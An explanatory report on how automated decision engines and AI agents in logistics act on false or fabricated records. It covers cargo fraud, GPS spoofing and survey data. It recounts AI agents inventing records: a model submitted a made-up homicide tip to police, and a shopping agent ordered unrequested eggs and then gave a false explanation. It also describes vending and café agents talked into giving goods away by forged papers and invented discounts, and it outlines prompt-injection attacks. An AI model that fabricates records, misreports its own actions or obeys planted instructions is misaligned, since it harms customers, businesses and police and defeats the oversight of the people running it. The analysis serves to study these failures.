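# Automated decisions on false information: how AI-run operations fail and what human checks can do

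## How an automated decision engine turns data into action

An automated decision engine is software that takes in data, chooses an action and carries it out without waiting for a person. Retailers use them to reorder stock and change prices, freight companies to book delivery times and pay carriers, and banks to release or block payments. Many are old and simple, such as a stock system that orders more milk whenever the count falls below 40 cartons. A newer type, the AI agent, is built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots). It plans steps and uses tools such as email, ordering systems and databases.

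All of these systems depend on their data being true. If a database lists a delivery that never took place, an engine that is working correctly will still pay for it.

### From an event to an action

Six steps lead from something that happens in the world to the consequences of an engine's action.

1. Event: a truck breaks down on the motorway.
2. Report: the driver phones the office, or a tracking device sends a position.
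3. Record: a clerk or a program enters the message, and the database now holds a shipment number, a status and a new arrival time.
4. Decision: the engine reads the record and selects an action.
5. Action: software sends an order, a message or a payment.
6. New records: the action leaves entries of its own, such as an order number, a changed booking or a debit.

The engine works from database records and cannot observe the events they describe. It cannot distinguish a false entry in the right format from a true one unless it has other data to compare it with. Records also leave out detail. A driver may say that a repair will take two hours, or perhaps four, but the record gives an arrival time of 16:00 because the database has no field for the doubt. The engine's decisions then create new records, which it uses in later decisions. Once it has placed a replacement order, the next stock calculation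 counts those goods as on their way, whether or not the order made sense.

Most companies keep their records in several places. In FedEx's *2026 Future of Logistics Intelligence Report*, 66% of teams used three or more systems to manage shipments and only 4% used one. Some companies merge the data into what the industry calls a control tower. McKinsey's *Creating value from AI and digital capabilities in logistics operations* describes a food manufacturer whose control tower combined four transport systems, covered roughly 20,000 shipments a week and refreshed hourly. Just before a refresh, the combined data can be almost an hour out of date, even if all four systems are right. Data from trading partners can also be incomplete or unreliable, which the research firm Gartner (2026) lists among the obstacles to wider use of AI in supply chains.

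C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker that manages 37 million shipments a year, provides a working example of the whole chain from data to action. In less-than-truckload freight, one truck collects goods from up to 20 shippers, and sometimes the record that should confirm a pickup is missing. Employees used to check carriers' websites and make calls, and if they could not find out what had happened, they ordered the pickup again. According to C.H. Robinson (2026), the second truck often found that the freight was still not ready, or that another truck had already taken it. An AI agent now phones the carrier, and a second agent decides what to do next. The slides in C.H. Robinson's *LeanAI* (2026) show the carrier's answer, such as that the driver collected the goods at 12:03, becoming tracking information in the system, and exceptions going to staff.

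By the company's own figures, the two agents handle 95% of these checks, can make 100 calls and 100 decisions at the same time, and have cut unnecessary return trips by 42%. These figures suggest that automation can reduce the harm from bad records as well as add to it, since the wasted trips came from a gap in the data that people had been too slow to fill. But the second agent's decisions now depend on whatever someone at the carrier said on the phone.

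### One late truck at an invented grocery distributor

Take a grocery distributor, invented here for illustration, that supplies supermarkets from a central warehouse. One morning its system receives a message that a truck carrying yoghurt, due at 10:00, will arrive at 16:00. The engine then does four things:

- It gives the truck's 10:00 place at the loading dock to another vehicle and books a new delivery slot at 16:00.
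- It calculates that the yoghurt will run out before the afternoon deliveries leave, and orders a replacement load from a second supplier at a higher price.
- It sends the supermarkets a notice that their yoghurt will come in the evening.
- It deducts a late fee from the payment due to the carrier.

If the message is true, this is good service. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) write that detecting a disruption, deciding what to do and acting once took days and can now take minutes. (Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells business software.) They add that a poorly governed system can make wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale.

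Now suppose a clerk at the carrier typed the wrong truck number. The yoghurt arrives at 10:00, but no dock is free. By evening the distributor has two loads of a product that spoils, the supermarkets have rearranged their staff for nothing, and the carrier disputes the fee. Even after someone corrects the arrival time, the order book still shows a second load, the supermarkets still have the notice, and the carrier's file still shows a late delivery, which may count against it when the engine next chooses a carrier. Somebody has to find and reverse each of these.

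The work may also pass between several programs. C.H. Robinson has separate agents for quotes, carrier assignment, documents, tracking, orders, appointments and settlement, and planning software coordinates them. In such a system, the agent that settles the bill may work from a record that another agent wrote and never handle the original message.

The invented distributor's engine takes 20,000 actions a day. Of these, 0.1% rest on a false record, and each of those costs the company €400 on average in spoiled goods, extra trips, refunds and staff time. The daily loss is therefore:

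20,000 × 0.001 = 20 wrong actions

20 × €400 = €8,000

An engine with these numbers is right 999 times out of 1,000. The cost of a mistake also varies widely around the average. A mistaken notice may cost almost nothing, while a mistaken order may cost several thousand euros. Five false messages like the one about the truck would be enough to cause 20 wrong actions, since that message alone caused four.

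### Fixed rules, predictions and agents

How an engine responds to unforeseen input depends on how it makes decisions. The simplest engines follow fixed rules, such as "if the truck will be more than 60 minutes late, book a new slot". When the input does not fit the rule, the process usually stops. FedEx's promotional article *Agentic AI* gives the example of a conveyor that sorts packages by postal code and needs a person to step in when a barcode is unreadable. The stop is an unintended safeguard, and it catches only visibly broken data. If a barcode is readable but contains the wrong postal code, the conveyor sends the package to the wrong city.

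Other engines rely on statistical prediction. A model learns patterns from past data and produces a number, such as tomorrow's demand for yoghurt or the probability that a truck will be late, and the engine acts when the number crosses a threshold. The model normally returns a number for any input in the right format, even one unlike anything in its past data. If a supermarket closes for a week of building work, its sales records show zero. A model without information about the closure may then predict too little demand for the reopening, causing the engine to order too little stock. Models do not include protections against this by default, but designers can add a test for unusual inputs or prevent the engine from acting when the prediction is too uncertain.

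AI agents can work with material that a fixed rule can't process, such as a rambling email or a phone call. Jason Traff, chief executive of the transport software company Shipwell, told a conference in 2025 that agents are strong at adapting to new variables, while AI-based workflow automation is strongest at recognising patterns, as S&P Global (2025) reported. If an agent receives an email about the late truck saying "use the usual arrangement", it can search older messages for the arrangement, ask the sender, or guess, and not all of these options are safe. This flexibility makes agents attractive to companies, but it also removes many of the points at which a person used to look at the problem, and a plausible guess leaves the same kind of record as a confirmed fact.

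Real systems combine these methods. When a customer emails C.H. Robinson for a price, an AI agent passes the request to a separate pricing engine and emails the quote back, on average in about half a minute. A wrong price could come from the agent misreading the email or from errors in the pricing engine's data, and the quote would look the same in both cases.

### How much a person takes part

Companies also choose how much control people have over the system's actions. *Human in the loop* means an action waits until a person approves it. *Human on the loop* means the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under full automation, people learn of the action afterwards or never. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, defines human on the loop more strictly. Under its definition, people set the limits in advance, can halt the system in real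 time, and audit a sample of its actions later. It also requires the permitted actions to be reversible and bounded in their consequences.

In the late truck example, a dispatcher in the loop would review the replacement order and approve it before it went out. A dispatcher on the loop would watch orders appear on a screen and could cancel one until the supplier loaded the goods. With full automation, the dispatcher might only discover the order in the next day's figures. Strictly speaking, software that must wait for approval is not an automated decision engine for that action, though it may be one for its other actions.

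There are also finer scales, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea machines. The levels of driving automation for cars are a later example. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only in risky situations specified beforehand, while an observer can only monitor.

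They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act intentionally. Agency depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. A company therefore has two separate controls. It can take away the agent's access to the payment system, or leave the access in place and require approval for each payment. The distributor could let its engine send notices freely but require a person to approve payments.

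Businesses use these labels more loosely than the definitions here. One C.H. Robinson slide lists "Human in the Loop" as the last step of the quoting process, after the agent has emailed the price. The person gives feedback to improve later quotes, which may be valuable but doesn't stop the one just sent. Even a real approval step can be useless if the person lacks the time or information to object.

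### What logistics firms allow in 2026

The most detailed figures on what agents may do alone come from a survey of nearly 2,000 warehouse and supply chain professionals in 21 countries, by a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Mecalux, a supplier of warehouse systems. *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational Decisions* (Maritime Logistics Professional, 2026) reports that human on the loop was the most common arrangement. The shares below are of the agent uses respondents described, not of companies.

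| Decision an agent makes without human approval | Share of agent uses |
|---|---|
| Moving inventory | 51% |
| Correcting data | 42% |
| Making commitments to customers | 22% |
| Making financial decisions | 12% |

Companies are evidently more reluctant to delegate decisions that directly involve money or a customer. The figure for data corrections deserves more attention than it is likely to get, because a correction changes the records that other decisions rely on, including financial ones. Corrections seem safe to delegate because they move no goods and cost nothing by themselves.

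The share of firms that use agents at all is harder to establish. In the MIT and Mecalux survey, 56% of organisations reported agents in large-scale deployment or full integration. Blue Yonder, a supply chain software company, found only 8% using them. Its *Top 5 learnings from the Supply Chain Compass 2026* describes a sample of 678 interviews at retail, manufacturing and logistics companies with revenue above $500 million. Part of the gap may come from the samples, since the first survey covered warehouses and the second whole supply chains, and part may come from what respondents count as an agent.

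Other evidence suggests a lower figure for deep use. In January, the consulting firm BCG (2026) surveyed more than 180 logistics providers and shippers. About 40% of the providers had taken AI of any kind beyond pilot projects, and about 10% had scaled it across core operations. The share with AI in core operations was 31% in Asia Pacific, 14% in North America and 6% in Europe. *42% of Logistics Leaders Still Holding Back on Agentic AI*, in Material Handling & Logistics, reports a November 2025 survey by the software company ORTEC, in which 42% of organisations were not yet exploring agents. Even in the MIT and Mecalux survey, about three in four applications had been at their current stage for less than a year.

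A few large firms are well ahead of these averages. C.H. Robinson (2026) said in March 2026 that it had hundreds of connected agents, which processed orders in 90 seconds, and that it had automated appointments at 42,000 locations. Transport Topics, a trade newspaper, reports that agents have pushed automation past 90% at some freight brokers, and that DHL Supply Chain is giving agents more calls and scheduling while employees move to handling exceptions.

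RELEX's *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) found that 54% of supply chain leaders preferred that AI make suggestions and people decide, and that only 10% trusted AI with critical decisions without human review. The survey covered 514 leaders in January 2026, according to The Shelby Report (2026). RELEX sells planning software and expects leaders' reluctance to let AI decide alone to fade.

The larger published figures are forecasts. In the MIT and Mecalux survey, 57% of organisations expected AI to make or execute over a quarter of their day-to-day warehouse decisions on its own by 2028. Gieger and Metzger cite a Gartner projection that spending on supply chain software with agent functions will rise from less than $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion by 2030. Gartner (2026) also predicts that companies will resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031. In the same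 announcement, Gartner advises companies to restrict full automation to low-risk decisions for now, because the technology is immature and the necessary data is often unavailable.

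## What a fabricated input is and where it comes from

A fabricated input is a record that reports an event, identity, position or permission that nobody observed or granted, whether a person or a machine made it up. The false message about the late yoghurt truck came from an honest mistake. One truck was late, and a clerk typed the number of another. If the carrier had invented the delay to free the truck for a better-paid job that morning, the message would have been a fabricated input, and the distributor's engine would have responded the same way.

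A record is fabricated because of how it originated, whether or not anyone meant to deceive and whether or not it turns out to be true. An AI agent that fills an empty field with a plausible time has fabricated a record, even with no intention to deceive. A courier who marks a parcel as delivered while still sitting in the van has also fabricated one, because nobody has observed a delivery, even if the parcel is delivered ten minutes later. An engine that releases payment in those ten minutes is paying for a delivery that hasn't happened and may never happen.

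The origin of a bad record affects how it looks. Many typing errors produce something odd, such as a truck number that doesn't exist or a delivery in the year 2062. Someone who invents a delivery can choose a plausible time, a real address and an ordinary weight. Language models learn from real text, so the details they invent tend to be ordinary too. A filter for odd values will therefore catch many honest mistakes but may miss most fabrications.

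### Other kinds of bad input

The table shows how different kinds of bad input might reach the invented distributor.

| Kind of input | What happened | What the database contains |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Truck 418 broke down and a clerk typed 481 | Truck 481 is late |
| Stale record | Truck 418 broke down, but a mechanic fixed it within the hour and nobody sent an update | Truck 418 is six hours late |
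| Faulty sensor reading | The thermometer in the trailer stuck at 4°C while the yoghurt warmed to 12°C | The yoghurt is at 4°C |
| Prompt injection | Someone added a line to a delivery note telling AI agents to approve the invoice | A delivery note with an instruction in it |
| Fabricated input | Nothing happened, and the carrier made up a breakdown | Truck 418 is late |

Mistakes, stale records and faulty readings all start from a real observation. The clerk had heard about a breakdown, the old message was correct when the driver sent it, and the thermometer was measuring the trailer, though badly. Somebody can usually correct such a record by checking its source, for example by asking the driver, requesting a newer message or testing the thermometer. But checking the source of a fabricated input may only produce more false information. If the distributor asks a dishonest carrier whether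 the truck is really late, the carrier will say yes.

A prompt injection causes harm when an AI agent obeys it, whereas a fabricated input causes harm when a system accepts it as true. An instruction such as "Approve this invoice" is neither true nor false. It is harmless to a fixed-rule engine, which would store it as ordinary text, but a false delivery record can mislead any kind of engine, and people too.

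An attacker can combine a fabricated input with a prompt injection. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes a web page that gave visiting AI assistants a false story about a login procedure (the fabricated input), then told them to follow a series of links that would leak private data about their user (the prompt injection). Blocking instructions in web pages would have left the false story in place, and an assistant that doubted the story would have had less reason to follow the instructions.

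### Three borderline cases

Suppose a truck's tracker loses its signal for 40 minutes, and the tracking program estimates the truck's position from its last known speed. If the program labels the result as an estimate, the record correctly describes a calculation. If it writes the same number into the field for measured positions, the database contains an observation that nobody made. That mislabeled number is a fabricated input, even if the estimate is accurate and the programmer only wanted to avoid a gap on the map. Companies can do this to their own data without any fraudster being involved. Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same substitution on a national scale, using averaged incomes to claim that people owed money.

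A true document attached to the wrong shipment is harder to classify. Suppose a supermarket signs for a load of cheese, and the signed receipt ends up in the file for the yoghurt. The signature is real, the date is right, and an expert who examined the paper would find nothing wrong. The false part is the link, which turns a receipt for cheese into proof that the yoghurt arrived. If a clerk misfiled the receipt, this is an honest mistake, because a real observation was filed in the wrong place. If a driver attached it to get paid for yoghurt that never arrived, or a program attached it because it was the nearest match for an empty file, the driver or program invented the delivery. To classify the record, an investigator has to establish what it states about this shipment and whether anyone observed that, which can't be done by examining the document alone.

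A fabricated request can come from a customer's real email account if a criminal has stolen access to it. Suppose the criminal logs in with the correct password and asks a distributor to send Thursday's load to a different warehouse. The message would pass every technical test of its origin, but the customer never asked for the change, so the identity and permission recorded with the request are both fabricated. Verisk, an insurance data company, considers this more dangerous than merely imitating an address, because the criminal may have real account access, contact details that the recipient recognises, and knowledge of shipments already on their way.

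The stolen account also shows why the definition includes permissions as well as events. Forged board papers and false claims to a discount are other examples of fabricated permission. Nobody can photograph a permission or track it by satellite, so the only way to confirm one is to contact the person with the power to grant it, through a channel the fraudster doesn't control.

### False identities and papers

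In a fictitious pickup, thieves steal freight by posing as a legitimate carrier. They approach a shipper or freight broker under the name of a real company or one they control, and win the job. The booking then generates genuine paperwork with a pickup number, a time and the carrier's name. When a driver arrives with matching details, the warehouse staff have no obvious reason to refuse, so they load the goods onto the thieves' truck. Comparing the documents with one another adds almost no assurance, because they are all based on the same false identity.

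*Cargo theft has a new playbook* (Abbott, 2026) describes a wider shift among organised thieves from physical break-ins to fraudulent carrier identities, manipulated shipping information and diverted loads. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) adds that many complex schemes begin with the purchase of an existing carrier that has a strong record of completed loads. The record is accurate, but it reflects the work of the previous owners. A broker's software that scores carriers on their history would still rate the new owners highly, and a careful employee looking at the same history might too.

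In another method, thieves wait until a legitimate carrier has the load and then change the delivery address or the contact person. Checks on which carrier gets the job don't prevent this, because the job went to the right carrier. FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet releases Q2 cargo theft report to highlight rising financial losses* lists business email compromise, in which criminals misuse a company's email, among the ways thieves misdirected shipments in the second quarter of 2026. Verisk expects thieves who work by deception to concentrate more on such misdirection.

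The most widely quoted figures come from CargoNet, a Verisk business that records thefts and other supply chain crime in the United States and Canada. Verisk published the figures for the first two quarters of 2026 in *Incident volume falls as organized crime reshapes cargo theft landscape* and *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026). FleetOwner reported the third-quarter figures in *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026).

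| Period | Recorded incidents | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | 3,594 | Nearly $725 million |
| January to March 2026 | 767 | $131.6 million |
| April to June 2026 | 677 | $304.6 million |
| July to September 2026 | 547 | $718.9 million for the nine months from January |

Nine months of 2026 cost almost as much as all of 2025, with far fewer incidents. Thieves had already become more selective in 2025, when the average theft rose 36% to $273,990. In the second quarter of 2026, a few thefts worth many millions of dollars pushed up the total.

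These sums cover all cargo theft in CargoNet's data, including trailers that thieves simply drove away, so none of them shows the losses from identity fraud alone. They also change as information comes in. In an analysis for the 4 July holiday, Verisk put losses for the first half of 2026 at more than $359 million, while its two quarterly releases add up to $436 million.

The figures for fictitious pickups themselves are easy to misread. They made up 25% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026, against 18% a year earlier, which looks like rapid growth. But the total number of incidents fell by 33% over the same period, from roughly 816 to 547. The approximate number of fictitious pickups is therefore:

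Third quarter of 2025: 816 × 0.18 = 147

Third quarter of 2026: 547 × 0.25 = 137

By this count, fictitious pickups declined slightly while other cargo crime fell sharply. A company revising its defences should therefore give them a larger share of its attention than it did a year ago, particularly if it ships expensive goods.

The figures show that skilled criminals regularly put false identities into freight records and profit from it, and software that books carriers will receive some of those identities. They don't show how often automation was at fault, because Verisk's annual analysis doesn't separate loads that software assigned from loads that an employee assigned. A single theft can also involve both. A program might accept the false carrier, and a guard might then compare the driver's papers with the program's booking and let the truck leave. The $725 million is therefore not a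 measure of losses caused by automated decisions.

### False positions

Shippers often use location data to check what a carrier tells them, so false positions can undermine a defence against other frauds. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. Jamming drowns out those signals with noise, and the receiver normally shows no position. Spoofing replaces them with imitations, so the receiver calculates a wrong position even though it is working correctly.

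Jamming leaves a gap in the data, which an engine can at least detect. The gap becomes a fabricated input only if a program fills it with an estimate and stores the estimate as a measurement. Spoofing directly produces a complete record in the right format.

Large ships continually broadcast their name, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Other ships use the broadcasts to avoid collisions, and tracking companies collect and sell them. The position normally comes from the ship's own satellite receiver, so one spoofing transmitter on land can make dozens of ships appear in the wrong place on every map that uses the data. A crew can also broadcast a false position deliberately, for instance to hide a visit to a port under sanctions. Two tracking services that show the same position may therefore be repeating one false broadcast.

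Interference was heavy in the Gulf region during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, and tracking maps showed some ships on dry land. On 17 June two oil tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, collided in the Gulf of Oman and caught fire. Two days earlier, tracking data had placed the Front Eagle on land in Iran. The United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships, which leaves open whether false positions contributed. People were in charge of both ships, so this is at most a case of people acting on bad data from their instruments.

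Ships' officers also have radar and can look out of the window, but a program on shore that predicts arrival times may have only the AIS broadcast. If the broadcast places a container ship 300 kilometres from its real position, the program can cancel the trucks waiting for the cargo or book them for the wrong day. Software can easily reject a position on dry land, but a position that is wrong by 20 kilometres is much harder to notice if it is in open water and on a normal shipping route.

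### False events and proofs

Delivery companies ask for photographs because they cannot watch every doorstep, but a photograph is weaker proof of delivery now that AI can fake one. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) describes a case from Austin, Texas, in the last days of 2025. A driver for the food delivery company DoorDash accepted an order from Byrne Hobart, immediately marked it as delivered and submitted an AI-generated picture of the food at Hobart's front door. The food never came. DoorDash investigated, permanently banned the driver and gave Hobart a refund and credit.

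The fake image was good enough to pass a quick look. It roughly matched the leaded glass, tiled porch and doormat of the real entrance, according to The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas*. Hobart posted it online next to a photograph of the actual door. He conceded that such a story would be easy to fake, according to ARY News' *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (2026). A second customer in Austin then reported the same experience with a driver of the same display name. DoorDash's ban and refund are stronger evidence than either post, since the company could examine its own records.

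Before cheap image generators, a dishonest driver who wanted to fake a delivery normally had to go to the right door to photograph it. The photograph was useful as proof because faking it took almost as much effort as delivering the food. A generator removes most of that effort, but a company that once had good reason to trust photographs may keep accepting them out of habit.

The driver's entry put a false delivery into the system, and the customer discovered it quickly because he was hungry and standing at the real door. Press accounts don't establish whether software inspected the picture or released any pay because of it. A business customer might take far longer to notice. If a supermarket receives 60 pallets and the record shows 61, staff may not notice the discrepancy until someone counts the stock.

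People can also invent deliveries without faking pictures. Associated Press' *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025) reports that a former driver pleaded guilty in May 2025 to conspiring with others to steal more than $2.5 million by getting DoorDash to pay for deliveries that never occurred. The plea establishes that the deliveries were fictitious. It is weaker evidence about automation, because getting paid for a false delivery is theft whether software or an employee releases the money. A food delivery earns a driver a few dollars, so the sum suggests that many payments can add up to a large theft without any one of them looking unusual.

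People with no money at stake can also fabricate events. For example, staff halted trains because of an apparently AI-made picture of a damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, England.

### Records that AI agents invent

AI agents can produce false records with no fraudster involved. The previous section described agents that phone carriers about missing pickups. If an agent mishears 12:03 as 12:30, it has made the equivalent of a typing error. If the line goes dead and it enters 12:03 because drivers usually arrive about noon, it has fabricated a pickup. Many firms also let agents correct data on their own. Each correction could be an improvement or an invention, and later readers cannot tell which if the database stores only the new value.

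A small case from November 2026 shows how little explanation an invented record may leave behind. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that Matt Smith, an investor, gave an AI agent a photograph of a shopping list and received 72 eggs, though the list had no eggs on it. The agent had put four cartons of 18 in the online shopping cart. In effect, the cart contained a request the customer had never made, and the shop treated it as genuine.

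Smith asked the agent why it had done this and posted the exchange online. The agent first replied that it could find no note explaining the choice of four cartons. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in the photograph. When Smith pointed out that the photograph had no such line, the agent agreed that it had added the eggs for no reason. Its second answer was plausible but described something that could not have happened, so a company that investigates a strange order by questioning the agent may get a second fabrication. A log that the software writes as each step happens would be better evidence.

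The agent in this episode may not have acted unsupervised. Its message refers to "the cart you checked out", which suggests that Smith completed the purchase himself. If so, the agent invented the item, a person approved it without noticing, and the shop packed and delivered it. The account rests on one customer's screenshot and doesn't indicate how often agents make such errors.

The better-documented case concerns the police in Philadelphia. On 9 October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions its Claude models had taken without authorisation. One category was sensitive forms that Claude had wrongly submitted on real websites. In the most serious example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them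 out.

One of those pages concerned an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips to the police. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it might have information about the case and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the website contained no description of a perpetrator. So the model had invented a witness, a sighting and the description that the sighting supposedly matched. It left the fields for name and contact details empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

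Anthropic had prohibited the model from signing in to websites, opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive. By the company's own account, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content for its task and did not aim to mislead anyone, but says further analysis may change this view. The model's intent would have made no difference to the police, because a tip form has no field for marking text as an example, so the sample text arrived as testimony.

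Nobody acted on the tip. It went to spam and never reached the centre where the department vets such information, according to the police statement in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Officials did not explain why it went to spam. The empty contact fields may have played a part, and if so, a fabricated tip with those fields filled in might have reached a detective. The spam filtering limited the harm in this case, but it is weak evidence that the police system can recognise invented tips in general.

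Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, then shut down the automated test behind it and added a validation step for future tests. The police learned of it when the company notified them on 7 October, and they found the entry in the website's records only after that, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic described the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. That measure covers only the company's own tests, so agents that other businesses connect to the internet can still fill in forms.

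## Why AI agents accept false claims

AI agents also act on other people's false claims. Suppose a supermarket manager emails the invented distributor and writes that head office has agreed to a 30% discount. An employee might remember that head office never grants discounts by email, or might ask a colleague. The distributor's agent has only the email, its instructions and the records it can search. If none of them mentions the discount, the agent may still accept the manager's word.

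Researchers and developers offer four main explanations for why AI agents accept false claims. Experiments have at least partly tested two of them, and the other two are still conjecture.

### Explanations that researchers have tested

A language model receives everything as text: its instructions, the conversation so far, the emails it opens and the results its tools return. Labels show where each piece came from, but a sentence that somebody has checked looks just like one that nobody has. (Prompt injection exploits the same property.)

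In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested whether the form of a claim changes how Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, treats it. The model had to give the colour code of a named item or abstain. Bronder planted a wrong code in the conversation and gave no other evidence for it.

| Where the wrong code appeared | Trials in which the model gave it as the answer |
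|---|---|
| An earlier message attributed to the model itself | 0 of 22, then 0 of 24 in a repeat |
| A tool result | 14 of 24, then 7 of 24 in a repeat |
| A tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| A tool result that the user had announced in advance | 57 of 60 |
| Ordinary text that the user had announced in advance | 60 of 60 |

The form evidently matters, but tool results aren't uniquely persuasive, since ordinary text worked just as well once the user had told the model to inspect it. The model gave about as many wrong answers with the warning label as without it, and when the planted code was correct, the label cut right answers from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. These results come from one model and one artificial task, and the drop from 14 to 7 in a repeat four days later suggests that the rates are unstable.

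The other tested explanation is that the agent often has no way to check what it is told. In a separate run, Bronder gave the same model a tool that returned the correct code. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time, including the 96 in which the planted code was wrong. Bronder had also reworded the task and invited the model to use the tool, so the tool may not fully explain the result. Even so, the result suggests that the model made errors in the other runs partly because it had nothing to check the code against.

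### Explanations that remain conjecture

Developers train language models to be helpful, and a helpful shop assistant may agree to whatever a customer asks. In *Project Vend* (2025), a report on an experiment with AI-run shops, Anthropic says it suspects this training caused many of its agents' bad decisions. That may be right, but the experiment did not compare the agents with a model trained differently, so there is little direct evidence for it.

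The last explanation is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. As a conversation grows, the rules at its start make up a smaller share of the text, and the oldest text may drop out. Developers have offered this explanation for two of the failures described below. A long history could make an agent easier to persuade, but it can't be the only cause, because the model in Bronder's conversations accepted false codes after only a few messages.

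### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Much of the field evidence comes from Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of small real businesses. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had run seven vending machines with six AI models and more than 500 users. Most of the machines were in AI labs and technology companies, where employees enjoyed trying to trick them, usually several times a day.

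In the first phase of Project Vend, a joint experiment with Anthropic, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money. For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company replaced the original model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat program.

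Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. It set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved.

The chief executive was less strict than those figures suggest. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic points out that both gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. The agents had largely shifted from discounts to refunds and credits, which the headline figure didn't count. The shop did start to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the chief executive.

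The agents also accepted claims about invented events. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, one employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted the claim. After more confusion, it announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

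### Forged board papers at the Wall Street Journal

Anthropic and Andon Labs then let outsiders try, installing a machine in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal in mid-November 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after it, described the three-week trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The machine, a cabinet and a fridge with a touch screen, had no sensors or locks, so Claudius's only information about the stock was what Stern typed in.

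The first version used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from the first phase of Project Vend. It followed its rules while only a handful of people could write to it, but began to break them when nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One reporter, Katherine Long, persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then declared a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, needed much less effort. He told Claudius that it was breaking a nonexistent company rule and must stop charging, and it set every price to zero. The agent also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and its losses passed $1,000.

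After a week, the developers switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash as supervisor. For a while the new pair refused price cuts and special orders. Long then sent Claudius a forged PDF that described the business as a public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring fun to the Journal's staff. Long also sent fake minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour Cash, which accepted the claims after the two discussed them, and everything became free again.

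An ordinary request for free snacks would have gone to the chief executive for approval. The forged minutes appeared to come from a board above the chief executive, so the agent that should have refused seemed to have orders not to intervene. A phone call to Andon Labs would have exposed the forgery in a minute, but neither agent checked with anyone who could have known whether the board existed.

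Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius might have lost track of its rules because its context window had filled up. That could explain why it gradually became less strict over 140 messages. It explains less well why Claudius accepted the forged board minutes, since an agent with all its rules still in context might also defer to a board.

### A stranger's discount at Andon Café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with human baristas and an AI agent called Mona as manager. Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had a budget of $21,000. According to The Star's *The barista is human* (2026), Mona was told to make a profit, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the practical details by itself. It arranged electricity, permits and suppliers, and hired the staff.

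A customer emailed Mona, "I've been given a 99% discount", and asked how to apply it. Mona replied that this was great and that the customer need only mention it at the till, where a barista could change the price. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, showed the exchange in the talk *Vending-Bench* as an example of how customers put pressure on agents (Petersson, 2026). The email treated the discount as already granted, and Mona explained how to use it without asking who had granted it. A barista could still have refused, but would then have had to contradict Mona, the manager.

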